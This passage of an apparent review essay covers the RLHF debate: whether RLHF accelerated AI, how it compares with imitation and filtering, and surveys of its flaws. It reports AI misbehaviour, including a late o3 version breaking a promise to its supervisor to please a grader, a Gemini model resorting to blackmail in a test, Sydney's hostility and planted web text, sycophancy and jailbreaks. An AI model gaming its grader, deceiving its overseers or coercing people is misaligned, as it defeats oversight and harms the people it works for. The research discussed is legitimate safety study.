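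Estimating how much the extra investment sped up AI involved more guesswork. Christiano thought a 2% to 5% rise in total investment might bring artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought money that followed ChatGPT would go towards general AI more directly than most AI investment and so have three to five times the effect, which would raise Christiano's one or two weeks to between 3 and 10. The rest of his estimate came mostly from a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse. Besides the lost time, he worried most about the number of companies now racing. A commenter replied that giants such as Microsoft and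 Google might welcome regulation that held back smaller rivals.

These estimates are for ChatGPT, and the effect of RLHF research must be smaller. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which on his figures would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well without RLHF, which would make RLHF's share very small. Both estimates should be lowered further to account for the chance that somebody else would have developed RLHF in time.

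In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He estimated that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He called them wild guesses, and said the acceleration was in one sense big for a single person. He had already said in the comments that the better argument for harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all.

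### Would supervised fine-tuning have done as well?

Habryka thought the disagreement probably depended on whether OpenAI could have trained a comparable ChatGPT by imitation alone. If it could have, RLHF did little to speed up AI.

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues had compared the two methods directly. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to those of a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. That is a large gain for a method that supposedly adds little to imitation. The final reinforcement learning took only about 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second), compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3. But the small computing requirement also supports Christiano's argument, because other companies would have had every reason to look for such a large gain for under 2%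 as much computing as GPT-3's training.

The contractors in this comparison did much the same job as those whose preferences had trained the RLHF model, so the test somewhat favoured RLHF. Supervised training could also have produced a better model than the one tested, which had only imitated answers written by people.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was a stronger example. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explained that OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human-written answers and on the model's own outputs that people had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF with a reward model. The web page *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), which reproduces what appears to be OpenAI's list, describes the two as having "similar capabilities". Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons suggesting a real but modest difference.

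This only partly supports him. OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The older model had also learned from human ratings, though without a reward model. One commenter suggested that RLHF prevents bad answers more than it improves good ones, which may matter more to a company deciding whether to release a product. Average scores on ordinary tasks would show little of that benefit.

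Habryka thought he had found a better test in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that became notorious for its hostility. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. Branwen later added that this had been confirmed. Habryka concluded that a chatbot trained with OpenAI's RLHF could succeed as a product, while one given only supervised training couldn't.

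Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, suggested instead in Communications of the ACM that Microsoft might have tried to apply an existing RLHF model to a newer system and found that it didn't work. Branwen's explanation seems better supported, but Sydney is a poor test of supervised training done well. Another commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither had been trained with RLHF. Sydney also searched the web during conversations, so users could plant text for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor data might be to blame but doubted it. He offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave failures much worse than ChatGPT's.

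The most useful evidence comes from Schulman, who told Patel that a single round of fine-tuning on human-written answers would not have produced something like ChatGPT. Even very good answers are hard for a model to imitate perfectly, he said, because they may be beyond what it can produce. Several rounds, with people editing the model's own outputs each time, could have come "pretty close", though this would have taken real work and been a bit more like reinforcement learning.

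He also thought the chat format itself mattered. Contractors had found it hard to say what made a text completion helpful, but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. Their judgements gave the chat model a more coherent personality and more sensible behaviour. He said that an earlier instruction-following model, which OpenAI had also trained with reinforcement learning, would have been decently close to ChatGPT if given a chat interface, but worse at getting facts right and knowing its limits.

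Christiano was probably wrong that plain imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, and Habryka was probably also wrong that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. A company without RLHF could still have built a good chatbot, but with more human labour and more attempts. That suggests a delay of months, although nobody in the dispute had evidence that could determine its length.

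### Christiano's later view

In October 2023 Christiano discussed the question with Patel and estimated the size of the overhang effect. He guessed that if AI were slowed by a year at that point, developers would later make up six to eight months by catching up on the easy improvements they had missed, leaving a net delay of four to six months. He thought this was worth having, because governments and the public were preparing for AI much faster than they had been two years earlier. He made an exception for a pause in which companies kept building chips and data centres, which he thought would do more harm than good.

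He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been harmful on balance, but much less harmful than speeding up AI in general. Without that publicity, people might have started paying attention only at GPT-4 or its successor, leaving less time before AI became dangerous. This view was more qualified than the one in his January post, where he expected the overhang to cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

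He said RLHF was a simple idea that was going to happen at some point, so his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". He agreed that alignment makes AI more usable for everyone, including authoritarian governments, but thought alignment research would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped AI up by as much as a year.

He also argued that if the only reason to want slower AI were to allow more time for alignment, alignment research could never do net harm by speeding AI up. That claim is too strong, because a project that makes a week's worth of alignment progress but brings dangerous AI a month closer leaves everyone else in the field a month less to work.

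## The technical limits of RLHF and whether they can be fixed

Segerie's January 2023 compendium lists 20 problems with RLHF, most of them taken from other people's posts and comments. He said it covered technical gaps, not whether RLHF research had harmed the world, although he says in the eighth item that reinforcement learning had already brought advanced AI closer. He wanted to replace the list with two or three underlying problems but said he was too confused to find them.

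Segerie borrowed a distinction from the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) between "vanilla" RLHF and RLHF "broadly construed." Vanilla RLHF is the narrow method behind ChatGPT, while the broader version is one component of a larger alignment plan, much as Shlegeris had described it. The 20 problems are with vanilla RLHF, and Segerie meant them as a list of what the broader version should solve.

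### The twenty problems

Segerie thought that three of the problems came mostly from weak models and might fade as models improved: ordinary mistakes, mode collapse (a strong bias towards a few answers or phrases) and the need to set the KL penalty more or less arbitrarily. Ordinary mistakes worried him most of the three. People could still get past most of ChatGPT's safeguards with carefully worded prompts. He said the 9 January 2023 version was easier to trick than the 15 December version because the public had disliked a chatbot that kept saying it was an AI developed by OpenAI. He predicted, without high confidence, that such failures would disappear.

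Segerie expected items 4 to 8 to matter more over time: goal-directed behaviour, self-preservation and sycophancy, deception, unreadable reasoning, and the growth in capabilities. To illustrate goal-directed behaviour, he retold Christiano's story that OpenAI had overtrained a model on a reward for positive sentiment, until it turned any prompt into a description of a wedding party. He took this as weak evidence that such training produces models that steer towards reward by whatever means work.

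Items 9 to 12 come from relying on human judgement, which is expensive, fallible and hard to extend to difficult work. That judgement also reaches the model only through a reward model that imitates it. Items 13 to 16 are about how shallow the effects of RLHF may be. A model that seems polite may still be capable of bad behaviour, and anyone who has its weights (its learned parameters) can cheaply train it to behave badly again. A model also starts out unaligned and has to misbehave before people can penalise it, so with a powerful system the start of training could be the most dangerous time.

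The last four are general problems, such as pointing a capable AI at a chosen goal and keeping it safe as its abilities grow, and Segerie acknowledged that no existing technique solved them. He wasn't very worried about one of them, getting an AI to accept being shut down, because he thought people could easily train a robot as clever as ChatGPT to allow it. Still, he concluded that vanilla RLHF solved none of the problems in Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone.

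The list contains fewer than twenty distinct problems. The items on deception, human error and oversight all describe the same problem, training on approval when people approve of wrong answers. The last four would apply equally to any rival method.

Segerie passed on a worry that base models reason in text people can follow, but that RLHF would let models bypass this check. The worry has held up well, though the later evidence comes from a different kind of training. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Koller proved that the language of a model's written reasoning can drift without limit under this training, but not under supervised fine-tuning. In experiments, the drift appeared when models were learning tasks the base model could not already do. Koller also proved that restricting the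 drift restricts the reward the model can expect to earn, so keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance somewhat.

Several studies cited by Casper and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied. However, the LessWrong essay that drew attention to this problem, known as mode collapse, was about text-davinci-002, which was the wrong example because OpenAI had trained it without RLHF. Less variety is also sometimes better. If an assistant is 90% sure that the answer is yes, it does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" nine times and "no" once.

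The item on self-preservation and sycophancy relies on 2022 research by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. They found sycophancy in large base models too, so RLHF can't be the only cause. Casper and colleagues concluded that RLHF had not fixed sycophancy and sometimes made it worse. They also concluded that it was still unclear how much of it RLHF caused.

### Is RLHF less safe than filtering or imitation?

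Shlegeris had said he saw no good argument that RLHF was more dangerous than filtering, and a commenter offered one. Human judges make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". In ordinary text, the qualities judges look for, such as careful-sounding reasoning, tend to correlate with the qualities they want, such as being right. Filtering selects from text in which that correlation still holds, while reinforcement learning changes the model and may break the correlation.

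Suppose that approval and truth are both scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they have a correlation of 0.5 across a base model's answers. If we draw 1,000 answers and keep the one that people approve of most, it will score on average about 3.24 on approval and half that, 1.62, on truth. But training could also raise the approval score of every answer by 3.24 just by teaching the model to sound sure of itself, which would not raise the truth scores at all.

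Sam Marks, who later worked on the survey by Casper and colleagues, built a fuller version with two others. In it, three habits share influence over each answer. The first makes answers both true and persuasive, the second makes them only true, and the third makes them only persuasive. Training for persuasiveness gives all the influence to whichever habit persuades best. If that is the third, the AI learns nothing about truth.

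Neither example includes the KL penalty. Shlegeris replied that perfect training with the penalty only reweights the base model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward $r$ is the approval score above, this raises average approval by $1/\beta$ and average truth by $0.5/\beta$. Setting $\beta$ to 0.31 raises approval by about 3.2 and truth by about 1.6, the same as filtering.

The penalty discourages the other route because it is a bigger departure from the base model. For these two scores, the KL divergence of a shift that brings truth along, and of one that leaves truth where it was, are

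$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3.24^2 \approx 5.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\times\frac{3.24^2}{1-0.5^2} \approx 7.0$$

Both shifts earn the same approval, so a model trained to maximise reward minus the penalty should choose the cheaper one.

This answers the argument if the optimiser is perfect, but real training may fall short. Marks doubted that a real model could always represent the reweighted answers. The reward model may also make rare but enormous errors. One commenter imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one nonsense sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Filtering for rewards above 99 would pick the nonsense about once in 10,000 tries. Under the KL penalty, $\beta$ would have to be above roughly 7,000 to keep the nonsense from dominating the outputs. At that value, a sentence scoring 100 becomes only about 1.4%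 more likely relative to one scoring 0, so the training would have almost no effect. Capping the rewards would prevent this, but it requires knowing where to set the cap.

Filtering also looks safe partly because nobody does much of it. In the two-score example, raising approval by 5 would take around two million samples per answer. Another commenter suspected that filtering hard enough to please people as much as RLHF does would bring back many of the same problems.

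Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had compared filtering with reinforcement learning at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and then fell as they optimised harder against a small one. For a given score from the small model, both methods got similar scores from the large one, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the base model. This counts against the idea that filtering is much safer. But the commenter who had raised the original argument replied that the large model stood for people's ordinary clicks, and that the real worry was how those clicks differ from what a research group would conclude with unlimited time. The experiment did not measure that difference.

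Imitation should be safer in one respect, because a model trained to copy good human answers is not rewarded for fooling a judge. But companies now often train models to copy other models. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined a version of Google's Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning. It showed confusion about the date, and in a highly contrived test it resorted to blackmail. They traced both habits largely to the model whose answers it had copied. Using a different model's answers for some small sets of prompts removed the habits, but deleting those prompts did not. Imitation could therefore pass on a bad habit that the copied model had learned through reinforcement learning.

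### Which problems are fundamental

In a July 2023 survey drawing on more than 250 papers, Casper and colleagues describe 23 problems with RLHF. They classify 13 as tractable, meaning that better practice could address them within RLHF, and 10 as fundamental, meaning that any method that overcame them would no longer be RLHF.

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
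| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | Choosing representative judges (tractable); judging work too hard for people (fundamental) |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | Testing the reward model (tractable); representing a diverse society with one score (fundamental) |
| The model in training | 4 | 2 | Prompts that defeat its safeguards (tractable); learning a wrong goal from correct rewards (fundamental) |
| Training both models together | 2 | 0 | Reward errors that build up as the outputs change (tractable) |
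| Total | 13 | 10 | |

Eight of the ten fundamental problems concern people's judgements or the model that learns to predict them. Switching from reinforcement learning to filtering would therefore leave most of these problems unsolved.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. They count careless mistakes by judges as tractable because companies can clearly reduce them, though not eliminate them. By that standard, some of the problems they call fundamental seem misclassified. For example, a limited budget forces a choice between more feedback and better feedback, but nearly everything people buy involves the same tradeoff. The classification also depends on how broadly one defines RLHF. People's inability to judge very hard work is a fundamental problem if they have no help, but Shlegeris and davidad would have counted training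 with AI-assisted judges, which is meant to solve that problem, as a form of RLHF.

Other problems on the survey's list are harder to dismiss as a matter of definition. In research the survey cites, people who had unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed over half of the critical errors. Evaluators in three large projects agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. Standard reward models treat such disagreement as noise, so they favor the majority's preference and may lose the minority's.

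The survey also gives an example in which comparisons fail to record how much better one option is. A judge always rates option A at 1. The judge rates option B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its value in the other 60% and rates it 0. B's average rating is 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to those comparisons would put A ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and training would then favour the option with a quarter of the average rating. Asking for scores would reveal the difference, but would bring back the inconsistency that OpenAI had used rankings to avoid. Casper and colleagues call this trade-off a fundamental problem.

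Many of their remedies change the feedback. Judges can mark particular passages instead of whole answers, rate the steps of a solution as well as its result, or get help from AI. They urge caution about AI help because people disagreed with AI-generated feedback up to 10% of the time in one experiment and up to 46% in another, and because someone has to make sure that the assisting AI is itself aligned. Developers can also use several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, or use human feedback earlier, to select the text the base model trains on.

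Because none of these fixes is complete, Casper and colleagues recommend several layers of protection that fail in different ways, including adversarial testing, outside audits and research into how models work internally. They concede that avoiding shared failures may be difficult, since many of RLHF's weaknesses are common in machine learning and the other layers may have them too.

They also want companies to tell the public or auditors how they chose their judges, what kind of feedback they collected, how they handled disagreement, and what their tests of both models found. They warn in the survey that cost would push companies to rely on free feedback from their users and that this feedback could be biased, as seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update.

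The post announcing the survey made a stronger accusation, that RLHF had undergone "capabilities capture". It said RLHF was supposed to be a stepping stone to better alignment methods, but its effect on what AI could do had become more prominent than its effect on safety. The discussion section of the revised paper sensibly leaves this out, because a list of technical flaws can't support it without the kind of evidence about products and investment that Habryka and Christiano had argued over.

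### Learning to pursue the reward itself

One fundamental problem is that a model may learn the wrong goal even if every reward it receives is correct. Casper and colleagues mention a scenario in which a model trained with RLHF ends up pursuing the reward process itself. In 2023 this worry was mostly theoretical. It is also hard to test, because a model that pursues a high score and a model that pursues its developers' intended goal will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

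Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested models for reward-seeking by changing what the models believed about their graders. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the automated grader preferred one style of Python code and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy wrote code in the style it had learned the grader preferred, the model was seeking reward. In each test, the researchers gave the grader and another party opposing preferences, because a model told only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. They used fine-tuning instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

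They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their preferences among the other three changed comparatively little.

The researchers then used a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The documents said either that the grader wanted finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

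| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one case, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, and reasoned that the tests would fail unless it finished the task. It then made the promise and broke it. The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. It stopped cheating when it came to believe that the grader would reward honesty.

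The usual way to correct a wrong goal is to train on more cases where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work here, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well in the new cases too. Researchers would need to know what makes the trait more common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Shlegeris coauthored, introduces a way to measure the training pressures that favour a trait.

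The o3 experiment used automated graders, so it is not direct evidence about human feedback. It does suggest that replacing human judges with automatic checks, as much of the newer training does, removes flattery more easily than it removes reward-seeking. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training also comes from only one run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Olmo may not have learned to seek reward. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warned that on a new model a poor setup could look the same as an absence of reward-seeking.
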